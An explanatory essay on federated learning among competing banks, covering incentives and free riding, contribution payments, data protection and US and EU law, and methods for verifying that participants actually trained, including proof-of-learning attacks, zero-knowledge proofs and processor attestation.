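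Economists studied information sharing between rival banks long before federated learning. In *Information Sharing in Credit Markets* (1993), Pagano and Jappelli modelled banks that know the borrowers in their own area but cannot tell safe newcomers from risky ones. If the banks share information, each can look up a newcomer's history. Their incentive to share grows with the number of people who move, the differences between borrowers and the size of the market. It shrinks if they fear that sharing will let new competitors in.

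Suppose sharing information would help a bank avoid 20 bad loans to newcomers each year, saving €2,000 on each, or €40,000 in total. Competitors could also use the information to court its 1,000 best customers, and the bank would have to give up €50 of profit on each to keep them. That would cost it €50,000, more than it saved, so it should not share. If there were twice as many newcomers, the bank would save €80,000 and sharing would pay.

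Lenders in many countries share such histories through credit bureaus. A false entry can come to light when the borrower it names, or another lender, disputes it. False model updates are much harder to dispute because they don't describe any particular borrower.

### Competitors that train together

Tsoy and Konstantinov applied similar reasoning to machine learning in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors* (2023). In their setup, firms negotiate over sharing data, use the data to improve their models, and then compete for customers. These firms are more willing to share if their products are less alike and if the learning task is harder, because extra data helps more with hard tasks. By this logic, a mortgage lender and a card issuer have more reason to cooperate than two card issuers do.

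*Duopoly Business Competition in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, by Huang and colleagues, concerns two companies that can train together but compete for the same users. An invented example shows why the stronger company might refuse. Customers value A's service at €100 and B's at €80, and each costs €50 to provide. B can cut its price to €50, which leaves a customer €30 better off, so A has to charge slightly less than €70 and earns almost €20 per customer. Joint training raises the value of both services to €110. Because the services are now equally valuable, competition pushes both prices down to €50. Customers are €60 better off instead of €30, but A earns nothing. A would join only if B paid it, or if the two companies received different models.

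A competitor may also join in order to mislead the others. In *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (2023), Dorner, Konstantinov and colleagues studied participants that want an accurate model for themselves and a poor one for their competitors. Such a participant can sometimes lie without making its own result less accurate. Suppose two banks want the average of their figures, 4 and 6. The second bank reports 26 instead of 6, so the coordinator announces 15 instead of 5. The second bank knows that its lie raised the average by 10, so it subtracts 10 and gets the right answer, while the first bank is left with 15. If both banks lie in this way, neither learns anything useful.

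Dorner and colleagues showed that payments can make honesty the best choice. For example, the banks could agree on a fine of €1 times the squared distance between their reports. The second bank would pay €4 for honestly reporting 6, and €484 for reporting 26. But like the median, the fine would penalize a bank whose report differs because it is the first to see a new type of fraud. Smaller fines should be enough for fraud models, where banks gain little by misleading one another.

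### Free riding

Most self-interested banks would have more reason to let the others do the work than to sabotage the model. Suppose each of five banks spends €300,000 a year on preparing good labels, and each bank's data is worth €100,000 to every member, including itself. If all five contribute, each gains €500,000 − €300,000 = €200,000. If one bank stops contributing, it loses the €100,000 from its own data but saves €300,000, so its gain rises to €400,000. Every bank has the same incentive to stop, and if they all did, there would be no shared model.

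Besides returning the old model with added noise, a free rider can train on a small or outdated sample or leave out its newest fraud cases. A bank that does this is hard to distinguish from an honest bank with little fraud.

*TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (European Union, 2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes two ways to judge a participant's contribution. One is to add the participant's update to the shared model and see whether its predictions improve. The other is to measure how far the participant's local training moved the model's weights. A free rider can fake this movement by adding more noise, and researchers disagree about whether a large movement is a good sign when participants' data differ. Both tests also require access to individual updates, which secure aggregation hides.

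A consortium can instead tie each member's benefits to its contribution, for example by giving inactive members only last year's model. This works best for fraud, because an old model misses new schemes. The consortium has to set a minimum contribution, such as a number of confirmed cases per year, and small banks may not be able to meet a minimum designed for large ones.

### Paying for contributions

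Banks could also pay one another according to what their data adds. The usual method is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of cooperation. Suppose Bank A's data alone would produce a model that catches 60 frauds in a common test, Bank B's would catch 50, and together they would catch 80. The banks imagine joining one after the other, record what each adds, and average over the possible orders:

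| Order of joining | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 60 | 20 |
| B, then A | 30 | 50 |
| Average | 45 | 35 |

A gets credit for 45 frauds and B for 35, which adds up to 80. For $n$ banks, if $v(S)$ is the number of frauds that a group $S$ catches together, bank $i$'s share is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

where the sum runs over all groups that do not include the bank.

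The banks then have to convert the shares into money. If 50 of the 80 frauds would have cost A and 30 would have cost B, A benefits from 50 but has credit for only 45, so it should pay B the value of five frauds. Under this rule, First Union would probably have owed Chase money in the JAM experiments, since only First Union gained from the exchange.

Overlapping data can distort the shares. A and B would both have caught 30 of the same frauds (60 + 50 − 80 = 30), and the Shapley value splits the credit for these equally. If B joins through two subsidiaries that hold identical data, the credit for those 30 frauds is split three ways. A's share then falls from 45 to 40, while B's subsidiaries together get 40, up from B's original 35, even though B has added no data.

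False reports have a similar effect. If the banks report their own solo results and B claims 60 instead of 50, the shares become 40 and 40. A common test prevents this, but somebody has to supply the payment records for it. A test drawn mostly from A's customers will favour A's data, and a bank that mislabels its part of the test can make another bank's contribution look harmful.

Measuring each bank's contribution also takes a lot of computation, because the exact calculation requires a model for every possible group of banks. Five banks can form 31 groups, ten can form 1,023 and twenty can form over a million. The banks could reduce the work by sampling some of the possible joining orders, or by recombining the updates from a single training run instead of training again. Recombining requires access to each bank's updates, so a consortium that uses secure aggregation would have to give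 up some secrecy or do the calculation under encryption. A handful of banks of similar size may do better with equal fees and a minimum standard for data than with an exact division.

### Admitting members

The banks must first know who is taking part. *A Distributed Trust Framework for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Abramson, Hall and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a group of hospitals. A health authority gives each hospital a digitally signed credential, and a regulator gives one to the researcher who coordinates the training. The hospitals and the researcher check each other's credentials before exchanging any model.

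A public ledger holds the issuers' identifiers and keys, the format of the credentials and a list of revoked ones, so a hospital can prove its status without anyone contacting the authority. The hospital also proves that it knows a secret number tied to the credential, so a stolen copy is useless. Abramson and colleagues expect a legal agreement to determine which issuers are trusted.

A banking regulator could issue such credentials to licensed banks. This would stop a coordinator from inventing members to isolate one bank's update, as in the attack on secure aggregation described earlier, but a licensed bank could still send a false update.

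### What a shared ledger can record

Some designs extend the ledger to the training itself. Every member holds a copy, and each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so anyone who altered an old entry would break the links after it. A round could work as follows:

1. Each bank signs and posts a hash of its update, its name, the round number and a secret random number.
2. When all the hashes are in, the banks send their updates to the party that combines them.
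3. That party posts a hash of the new shared model.
4. Each bank compares the posted hash with the model it received.

The first step stops a free rider from waiting for another bank's update and copying it. The last step exposes a coordinator that sends different models to different banks. In a later dispute, an auditor can ask a bank for its update and check it against the hash.

A false update has just as valid a hash as a true one. The ledger can show that Bank B sent certain numbers on Tuesday, but not that B trained on real payments, labelled them correctly or trained at all.

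A ledger can also run a program that averages the updates, which would remove the need for a separate coordinator. Every member's computers would then process the updates, so the banks would have to encrypt or mask them. J.P. Morgan's *FedSyn* (2025), a method for jointly producing artificial data, instead relies on an entity the members trust to combine the updates, on a blockchain open only to approved participants. J.P. Morgan tested the method on public image datasets and had not put it into production.

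Permanent records also create a legal problem. Abramson and colleagues warn that putting some identifiers on a ledger could breach data protection law, and so could recording model updates that contain personal data.

### Whether model updates are personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people. It clearly covers a bank's training on its own customers' records, and the bank needs a legal basis for this even if no record leaves the bank. It is less clear whether GDPR also covers the model updates the bank sends out.

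In the European Union paper, the EDPS warns against assuming that either updates or finished models are anonymous. When designing the system, the organisation responsible for the data has to assess, case by case, whether someone could extract information about an individual from what the participants exchange. The EDPS expects that reconstructing records will often be impossible and otherwise work for only a fraction of them.

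A bank's legal assessment depends on the technical choices described earlier, such as the batch size and whether the coordinator sees individual updates. The bank should therefore base the assessment on attacks against its own system, and repeat it when the batch size or the coordinator changes.

Banks need to assess separately whether the finished model is anonymous. According to *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, a summary by the law firm CMS, European data protection authorities treat a model as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting training data about individuals is negligible and the risk of obtaining it through queries is insignificant. A bank that cannot show this has to treat every copy of the model as personal data, including those held by its competitors.

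### The Finterai case

Finterai, a Norwegian start-up, wanted to help banks detect money laundering with federated learning. According to Finanstilsynet (2022), Norway's financial regulator, Finterai entered a sandbox for artificial intelligence in November 2021. A sandbox is a programme in which a company works through legal questions with a regulator. Norway's data protection authority ran Finterai's sandbox, and Finanstilsynet advised on financial law.

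The Norwegian Data Protection Authority's *Finterai* summarises the conclusions, which were non-binding guidance. The authority found that the banks would always have decisive influence over why and how the system used personal data. That makes them "controllers", who are responsible for using the data lawfully even if they hire a specialist. Finterai would probably be a "processor", working on the banks' behalf to look for weaknesses in the models and make sure they contained no personal data.

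The second conclusion was that federated averaging conflicts with the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, which allows an organisation to collect only the data it needs. Averaging works best if every bank records the same fields. But anti-money-laundering law requires banks to collect more about risky customers than about others, so banks with different customers rightly hold different data. For example, a shared model might use the source of a customer's wealth. A savings bank with ordinary wage earners may have no reason to ask for this, and wanting to join a consortium would be a poor justification for collecting it.

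The authority did not rule out a small set of fields that every bank must have, but it recommended letting banks wait to collect data until they know they need it. A consortium could follow this recommendation by testing a field at the banks that already hold it and adding it only if it improves the model. It could also design the model to work when fields are missing, though this would probably reduce accuracy.

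The Norwegian Data Protection Authority judged the risk that someone could reconstruct personal data from a trained model to be low, but hard to evaluate. Attacks have improved since then, so a bank should not rely on that judgement today. The authority also noted that the system relied heavily on cloud services, which require expertise in data security.

Later Norwegian sandbox projects examined sharing records. *Datadeling for å bekjempe bedrageri* (2026), by DNB, Nordea, SpareBank 1, Eika Gruppen and Norsk Regnesentral, found considerable room to share information to fight payment fraud. Norwegian law lets payment firms exchange payment information when necessary to prevent, investigate or detect such fraud. The participants concluded that this includes scams in which the customer makes the payment, and that financial law permits a central hub, although the hub's legality depends mainly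 on the GDPR.

Banks had less room to share data against money laundering than against fraud. In a project with Eika, a group of almost 50 local savings banks, the Norwegian Data Protection Authority reports that current rules allow "some, but limited" data sharing. The same banks could therefore find it easier to build a joint system for fraud than for laundering, although the two crimes often involve the same accounts.

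### Sharing under US law

In the United States, Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 protects financial institutions from liability when they share certain information. The section mentions only money laundering and possible terrorist activity, according to Clyde & Co's *FinCEN Issues New Guidance on Section 314(b) Information Sharing* (2026). On 12 June 2026, FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime agency, said in guidance that the protection also covers information about suspected fraud. The agency reasons that money laundering includes transactions with the proceeds of certain crimes, including many kinds of fraud.

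According to McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b) information sharing includes fraud* (2026), a bank that suspects fraud may share information under Section 314(b) without identifying the proceeds. Banks may share personal data and automatic alerts, including in real time. The receiving bank needs no connection with the person concerned, but both banks must have registered with FinCEN. Foreign banks qualify only if US law requires them to run an anti-money-laundering programme, which excludes many potential members of an international consortium.

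Two bank regulators followed up on 9 July 2026. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued its *Notification* (2026) encouraging banks to share information, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) sent banks a letter on the same subject. Sharing is still voluntary, and lawyers disagree about how much pressure these documents put on banks. Sidley's *Beyond AML* says regulators clearly now expect broader use of the protection, while McDermott thinks it remains to be seen whether examiners will expect it.

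The guidance is also only FinCEN's interpretation of the statute. *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* (Pape, 2026) reports that the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, welcomed the guidance but wants Congress to write the protection into law.

It is less clear whether the protection covers model updates. The examples listed by the U.S. Department of the Treasury include fraud indicators such as a newly added payee followed by a large transfer, which is the kind of pattern a model learns. But a bank computes its updates mostly from the payments of customers whom nobody suspects. It could argue that the purpose is still to identify suspicious activity. That argument would not work for a model that predicts ordinary loan defaults, since those are not crimes. A bank that wants certainty should ask FinCEN before training starts.

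Sharing model updates could also break the rules on suspicious activity reports. US banks are not allowed to reveal whether they have filed such a report, except to discuss a joint one. Laundering models often use past reports as labels, and as shown earlier, an update can reveal the label of a record. A coordinator that recovered both the record and its label would learn that a bank had reported a particular customer. Banks can reduce this risk by training on confirmed cases where they have them, and by hiding individual updates with secure aggregation.

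### European partnerships and competition law

Article 75 of the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from 10 July 2027, allows banks and other firms to form partnerships for sharing information. Members must assess the effects on data protection and notify their supervisors, who check the arrangements before sharing begins. Members may share only what is strictly necessary, and only about customers who appear to pose a higher risk or whose risk they cannot judge without more information.

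Article 75 fits shared warnings better than shared training. A model must also be trained on ordinary customers' data so that it can recognise normal payments. If model updates count as personal data about those customers, Article 75 does not seem to cover the updates. If the updates are anonymous, the banks may not need Article 75.

Members may share information produced by machine learning only if humans have adequately overseen the process. They must also assess any shared information themselves before using it to make decisions about a customer, so a bank could not close an account solely because a partner's model had flagged it.

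Competition law applies even if no personal data is involved, because it restricts what competitors may tell one another about their business. In *Asnef-Equifax* (2006), the leading European case on credit registers, the Court of Justice held that a register through which lenders share borrowers' histories does not, in principle, restrict competition if the market is not highly concentrated, the system does not reveal which lender supplied the information, and access is open on non-discriminatory terms.

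These conditions are a useful guide for joint models, though no court has said how they apply to federated learning. A consortium of a country's three largest banks would struggle to meet the first. Updates that expose one bank's fraud rate or lending strategy could violate the second, so secure aggregation may help banks comply with competition law as well as protect customers. Under the third, a consortium might be able to exclude a small bank because it has too little data, but excluding it because it is a competitor would be much riskier.

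The banks should also limit a joint credit model to predicting the probability of default, so that each bank still chooses its own interest rate. A joint model that recommended rates could lead them all to charge the same, which A in the earlier example might have wanted in order to protect its €20 margin.

### Who answers for the model

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on bank models, with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2. They also withdrew a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew 1997 guidance on credit scoring. Many discussions of US rules for bank models still cite SR 11-7.

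The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers machine-learning models other than generative AI and AI agents, so it applies to most of the fraud and credit models described here. It does not set enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They may still act if poor model management leads to legal violations or unsafe practices.

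The guidance does not mention jointly trained models. The closest part covers vendor models, where the vendor may not let the bank see its code or data. The Federal Reserve still considers it sound practice to understand the model's design and the data behind it, test it and monitor its results. Each bank is ultimately responsible for managing its own risk. A consortium member is in a similar position to a vendor's customer, except that it helped build the model and has no outside supplier to hold responsible.

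A bank can inspect the weights and test the model on its own customers, but the shortage of fraud cases that led it to join also limits what the test can show. Suppose the model catches 12 of the 20 frauds in the bank's test data. The recall is 60%, but with so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be between 36% and 81%. If five such banks add up their results and the model caught 60 of 100 frauds, the range narrows to between 50% and 70%. They can compute these totals with secret sharing, so no bank has to reveal its own result.

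The combined figure can look good even when the model works well at four banks and badly at the fifth, so each bank still needs its own test. The Federal Reserve also advises banks to consider errors that could affect several models at once because the models share data or assumptions. In a consortium, no single bank would see the full extent of such an error.

A contract can divide the costs of a failure among the members. It can require them to document how they label fraud and to let an independent auditor inspect their records, and it can make a bank pay for damage caused by its careless updates. It should also specify what happens when a member leaves, since that member's data will already have shaped the model. But the contract cannot transfer the duties a bank owes its customers.

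A US lender that refuses a loan has to give the applicant specific reasons, even if the model learned them from another bank's borrowers. With federated averaging, the lender has the whole model and can work out which facts lowered the score. With the vertically split decision trees described earlier, only the partner knows some of the thresholds, so the lender has to secure the right to have them explained before it uses the model.

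## Checking that another party did the training it reports, from 2021

A contract can require each bank to make five passes through its records per round, but the other banks see only the update it sends. A bank that makes one pass instead of five saves most of the computation, and its update still looks plausible. The banks have the same reason to doubt a bank that trains a model for the others on its own processors, or a coordinator that averages their updates.

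The obvious way to check reported training is to repeat it. That takes as much computation as the original training, and whoever does it needs the records the model was trained on. Most research has tried to reduce the computation. For banks, access to the records is usually the harder problem, because their fraud and credit models are small and take little computation to retrain.

### Rerunning a sample of the steps

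Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that a verifier rerun only part of the training:

1. The trainer saves the weights every $k$ steps. It also logs which records it used in each step, their hashes, and settings such as the learning rate.
2. The verifier picks some of these intervals, loads the saved weights and asks for the records that the trainer used next.
3. It repeats the $k$ steps and compares its result with the next saved weights.
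4. It accepts the interval if the two lie within an agreed distance of each other.

The hashes prevent the trainer from inventing records afterwards to fit the log. The tolerance is necessary because two processors rarely get exactly the same result.

If a trainer has faked a tenth of the intervals, 20 random checks will find at least one fake with a probability of

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

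If a bank has faked only a hundredth of its training steps, random checks catch it with a probability of about 0.18. Random checks therefore work well against a bank that skips most of its training, but poorly against one that tampers with a few steps to plant a backdoor. Jia and colleagues instead checked the largest updates in each pass, because honest steps tend to be small and they expected a faked log to contain jumps.

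For a credit model with 4,500 weights, a thousand checkpoints take up only 18 MB. The records are the problem. If each pass has $S$ steps, and the verifier reruns $Q$ intervals in each of $E$ passes, the share of the records it can expect to see is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{Qk}{S}\right)^{E}$$

If the verifier checked one interval of five steps in each pass of 100 steps, then over 50 passes it would repeat a twentieth of the training but see $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or 92%, of the bank's data.

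### How faked logs passed the checks

*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) described the first attack. A cheat who has stolen a finished model invents the checkpoints that supposedly led to it, then alters the training data until it seems to account for each step from one checkpoint to the next. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Fang, Jia and colleagues, who include several of the method's original designers, found that this attack worked only if the verifier used long intervals between checkpoints and a loose tolerance. They also found attacks that needed less computation and did not depend on such settings.

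One of these attacks exploits the fixed tolerance. Suppose a weight has to get from 0 to 1, and the verifier accepts differences of up to 0.01. The cheater records invented checkpoints only 0.005 apart and reports settings under which real training would hardly move the weight. Rerunning any interval then gives a result within 0.01 of the next checkpoint, so the verifier accepts the fake even if it reruns every interval. The other attack exploits the predictable choice of intervals. A cheater who knows that the verifier will check the five largest updates in each pass through the data can compute those five honestly and invent the rest.

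A consortium can close some of these gaps by fixing the learning rate in advance and choosing the intervals at random. Fang and colleagues also suggest a tolerance that shrinks with the update. If $g$ is the update in the log and $g'$ the one the verifier computes, the verifier accepts only if

$$\lVert g - g' \rVert < \min\left(\lVert g \rVert, \lVert g' \rVert\right)$$

In the example, $g$ is 0.005. If the verifier's own update is 0.0001, the difference of 0.0049 is far above the limit of 0.0001, so the verifier rejects the interval. This rule stopped every attack known at the time. Fang and colleagues could not prove that it would stop new ones, because nobody has a precise model of how much honest results vary.

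### Settling a dispute between two trainers

If honest parties doing the same job always get identical results, a check needs no tolerance for small differences. When two parties' results differ, at least one of them is wrong, and a referee can find out which without repeating the whole job.

Both parties started from the same weights, so there must be a first step at which they diverged. The referee asks each for a hash of its weights at the halfway point. If the hashes match, the parties diverged in the second half. Otherwise, they diverged in the first. Each comparison halves the range left to search, so finding the step in a million-step job takes about 20 comparisons. The referee then reruns only that step.

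In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) adapted this idea to large models. Most of them work at Gensyn, a company that wants to train models on a network of processors whose owners do not trust one another. Their referee compares many hashes at a time instead of one. With 100 per round, three rounds are enough to search a million steps, and the parties repeat only about 1% of the training to produce the finer checkpoints. The referee then narrows the dispute from a single step to one operation within it, such as a matrix multiplication. Repeating that operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

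The client accepts the correct result as long as one of the parties is honest. If both return the same false result, there is no dispute and the client accepts it.

### Why two honest processors disagree

Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 disappears in the rounding. But 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Graphics processors divide long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and different models of processor divide them differently. The discrepancies grow over many training steps, and even the smallest one produces a completely different hash.

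Arun and colleagues wrote software that fixes the order of addition. The processor can still work on many entries of a matrix product simultaneously, but it always adds the terms within each entry in the same order. With this software, a language model with a billion weights took 67% longer to train on Nvidia's A100, a data-centre processor, and 374% longer on the smaller T4. The software requires 32-bit numbers and a single graphics processor per party, but developers usually train large models on many processors and at lower precision.

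Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, let processors do arithmetic in different orders and remove the resulting discrepancies by rounding. The trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds each layer's result to 32 bits, which usually makes the results match. They can still differ when a value lies close to a rounding boundary. If the processors rounded to whole numbers, for example, 2.4999 on one would become 2 and 2.5001 on another would become 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded, and an auditor who repeats the training rounds values near a boundary the same way.

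With this method, three types of Nvidia processor produced identical copies of a model with 23 million weights, and of another with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. For the larger model, the log grew by about 20 MB per step, though the auditor needed only about 20 of its entries. A dishonest trainer could choose roundings that favor it, but this would only let it choose among models that differ very slightly. Arun and colleagues object that the discrepancies between processors are not guaranteed to stay within the digits that rounding removes.

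### Who could repeat a bank's training

Both designs give the training data to a second party, and in Verde the referee has it too. A bank cannot give its customers' payment records to a competitor for this purpose. Repeating the training on the bank's own machines would reveal faulty hardware but not dishonesty by the bank.

An external auditor or a supervisor is a better candidate, because it may already have the right to inspect the records and can do so on the bank's premises. The check would take little computation. Srivastava and colleagues took seven seconds to train and audit one pass of logistic regression through 262,144 records with 1,024 fields each. The credit data of Fritsch and colleagues contain about an eighth as many numbers, so at the same speed an auditor could check 5,000 passes in a little over an hour. The bank would have to keep the exact records, the shared model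 from each round and the random numbers that set the order of the records.

Some parts of a joint project involve no secret records. If banks pool their processors to train a general model on public text, any of them can repeat another's work, and a referee can settle disputes. Banks can also check the coordinator's addition under secure aggregation. If the coordinator publishes the masked updates, every bank can add them up itself, while the masks still hide the individual updates.

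### Proofs that keep the records hidden

A zero-knowledge proof lets others check a bank's training without seeing its records. The bank publishes commitments to its records and its new weights, then proves that the agreed program, applied to the shared model and the committed records, produces the committed weights.

Such proofs rely on random checks of formulas rather than of training steps. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the sumcheck protocol, which many of these systems use to prove that a long sum is correct. Suppose a bank has committed to four numbers, 3, 1, 4 and 2, and claims they add up to 10. The formula $f(x,y) = 3 + x - 2y$ gives these four numbers when $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1.

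1. The bank adds $f(x,0)$ and $f(x,1)$ and sends the result, $g(x) = 4 + 2x$. The verifier checks that $g(0) + g(1) = 4 + 6 = 10$.
2. The verifier picks a random value for $x$, say 5, and calculates $g(5) = 14$.
3. The bank sends $f(5,y) = 8 - 2y$. The verifier checks that the values for $y = 0$ and $y = 1$ add up to 14, which they do (8 + 6).
4. The verifier picks a random value for $y$, say 3, which gives 2. It asks the bank to prove from its commitment that $f(5,3)$ really is 2.

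If the bank had claimed a total of 11, it would have needed to send a false formula for $g$. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false line would almost certainly give the wrong value at a random $x$. The bank would then have to send another false formula to match, and the last step would expose the false claim. Real systems pick the random values from an enormous range and mask the formulas, so that the masked formulas reveal nothing about the numbers.

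Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a million terms takes 20 rounds. Matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the computation in training a neural network, consists of such sums. For other functions, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in an agreed table.

Verification is quick, but the prover has to convert every intermediate result into whole numbers and commit to most of them. Xia and colleagues report that proving one fine-tuning step for a model with 7 billion weights takes about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. The computation fits on one processor only because the program handles one layer at a time.

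### What a proof costs

*zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents an early system for networks with millions of weights, which combines the proofs for different layers and steps instead of producing them in sequence. Kaizen, from 2024, proves complete training steps for an image network with 10 million weights. Its proof is small, at 1.36 MB, but *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) puts Kaizen's proving time at about 15 minutes per step, so a thousand steps would take more than ten days. Srivastava and colleagues cite 22 minutes per step, and needed six seconds to train and audit the same step by repeating it.

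For larger models, researchers prove only fine-tuning. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers LoRA, a method that leaves the large model unchanged and trains a small addition to it. Another system, VeriDP, lets a trainer prove that it clipped each record's gradient and added the promised noise, as differential privacy requires.

| System | What it proves | Weights in the model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
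| Kaizen | One full training step | 10 million | About 15 minutes |
| *VeriLoRA* | One LoRA fine-tuning step | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds |
| VeriDP | Clipping and noise for one record | Up to 11.2 million | 0.34 to 8.5 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | Score on an auditor's test | 13 billion | 131 seconds, for the main operations |

The researchers used different hardware and settings, so the times are only a rough guide to scale. The LoRA proofs take about a thousand times as long as the training steps. Proving that a finished model produced a particular answer has become much faster. Xia and colleagues cite the company Attestable, which reports proofs for a model with 31 billion weights at 53 tokens per second.

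A bank's model may be small enough for a full proof of its training. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2023 system that took 72 seconds, not counting preparation, to run and prove one training pass of logistic regression over 262,144 records. If the time is proportional to the amount of data, a pass through Fritsch and colleagues' credit records would take about nine seconds.

Many banks use boosted decision trees to detect fraud, often with software called XGBoost. Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, published the first proof of training for it. Two of them work at JPMorgan's AI research group. Growing a tree inside a proof would be very slow, so the bank trains as usual and then proves that the finished trees are the ones the algorithm should have produced:

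1. It runs every record through every tree and proves which leaf the record reaches.
2. It adds up the numbers $g_i$ and $h_i$, which SecureBoost also uses, for each leaf and each range of each field.
3. It proves that every split has the highest possible gain and that every leaf has the right value.

The bank can prove the training of many trees at once, because the finished model already contains the results that each tree passed on to the next. Accuracy was within 1% of ordinary XGBoost on three datasets, including one on credit defaults. In a test on random forests, a simpler type of tree model, the method was three to six times as fast as the closest earlier system.

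Melissaris and colleagues also found a flaw that can affect other proof systems. The arithmetic is modular, so with a modulus of 101, a gain of 107 would look like a gain of 6, and a cheat could use this to pass off a poor split as the best one. *ZKBoost* prevents this by also proving that every number stays within the proper range. The verifier has to take part while the bank produces the proof, so the bank would have to repeat the process for every other bank, or all the banks would have to rely on one auditor.

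### Proving the result instead of the work

In the method of Liang and colleagues, the trainer first commits to its finished model. The auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves how well the committed model predicts them. The trainer cannot tune the model to these texts because the model is fixed before the trainer sees them. The proof does not cover the training steps, so the length of the training does not affect it.

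A consortium could adapt this to hidden updates by asking each bank to prove that its update improves the shared model on a common test. A free rider who returned the old model with added noise would normally fail, and the proof would be closer to what the other banks care about than a count of training passes. But honest updates improve the model very little towards the end of training, and a valuable update that helps the model detect a new type of fraud might not improve its results on a test that contains no such cases.

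Panth and Nigam's April 2026 design for "verifiable" federated learning in fraud detection does not prove that a bank trained a model at all. The coordinator can calculate the integrity tags described earlier, so a tag is only a checksum, which can show that an update changed after the bank computed it.

Panth and Nigam argue that a cheating bank must choose its false update before seeing the random list, and so could pass only by luck. But in their protocol every bank, including a cheating one, calculates its tag after the list is public. A digital signature would protect updates in transit just as well as the tag. The evidence on speed is also weak, because they extrapolated the times for 1,000 banks from their simulation of ten on one machine.

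### Processors that sign for their program

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can provide similar assurance much faster, provided that the processor is sound. Attestation typically works like this:

1. The manufacturer gives each processor a secret signing key and certifies it.
2. A bank loads the agreed training program into the sealed area, and the processor computes a hash of the program.
3. Another bank sends a random number, so that the first bank cannot reuse an old statement.
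4. The processor signs the hash together with the random number.
5. The other bank checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and compares the hash with that of the agreed program.

The program can also include hashes of the records it read and the update it produced. The other banks then know that the update came from those records, without seeing them. To know what they have approved, the banks need to be able to build the program from its source code and get the same hash. The signature would still be valid if the program contained a mistake.

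Some graphics processors, such as Nvidia's H100, also have a sealed mode. To use it, the program on the main processor has to check the graphics processor's attestation and encrypt the data that pass between them, which slows training. Most of the fraud and credit models described here could be trained without a graphics processor.

The protection a trusted execution environment (TEE) gives depends on whose machine it runs on. *Google Cloud and Swift pioneer advanced AI and federated learning tech* (Dave and Santhanagopalan, 2024) describes a design in which the coordinator's server runs in a TEE while the banks train on their own systems. This helps protect the banks from the coordinator, but it does not show the coordinator or the other banks that a participant trained properly.

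### When the suspect owns the machine

Srivastava and colleagues warn that clients lose all security guarantees if an attacker extracts the attestation key from even one processor. Anyone with the key can sign a statement that the agreed program ran, even if it did not.

In 2025, several academic teams showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat these protections by attaching inexpensive equipment to the connection between the processor and its memory. Some teams extracted attestation keys from Intel server processors. One team also recovered secret keys from software running in the sealed area of an AMD processor, and showed that forged statements could undermine attestation for Nvidia's graphics processors. The manufacturers generally say that TEEs are not designed to withstand such physical attacks.

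The risk may be acceptable for a company that rents computers in a well-guarded data centre. But a bank that hosts its own machine is the party that attestation is supposed to check, and it can examine the hardware for as long as it likes. The banks could put all the machines in a neutral data centre, but then their records would have to leave their premises, even if only in encrypted form, and they would have to trust the data centre's staff.

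A bank is unlikely to attack a processor just to save a few hours of training. The coordinator's server is a more attractive target, because it may handle every bank's updates. If the banks also use secure aggregation, someone who breaks into the sealed area will find only masked updates and their total.

### Correct training on false records

A bank that labelled frauds as legitimate payments would still pass all these checks. An auditor who repeated its training would get the same weights, its zero-knowledge proof would be valid, and its processor would sign the statement. But the checks do tie the bank to a fixed set of records, which others can then question.

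*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the trainer first commits to its data and model and proves that the model was trained on that data. An auditor can later ask for the result of any calculation on the committed data, again with a proof. A consortium could ask what share of a bank's March payments is labeled as fraud, or whether a payment that another bank has reported as fraud appears with the right label.

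In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the proof also fails if the trainer uses a record that the agreed policy does not allow. Someone other than the trainer has to approve the records, and for payments between banks, the other bank could do this. Banks A and B both have a record of the cleaning firm's €9,400 transfer, so each could sign the other's entry. If Bank A changed the amount to €4,900 before training, Bank B's signature would no longer match. This check isn't available for payments between two customers of the same bank, because no other bank has a record of them.

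Signatures on individual records do not reveal omissions. A free rider could train on a tenth of its payments, all of them genuine. The banks could detect this by comparing totals. If the payment network carried 80,000 of a bank's payments in a month and the bank committed to 8,000, the bank should have to explain the difference.

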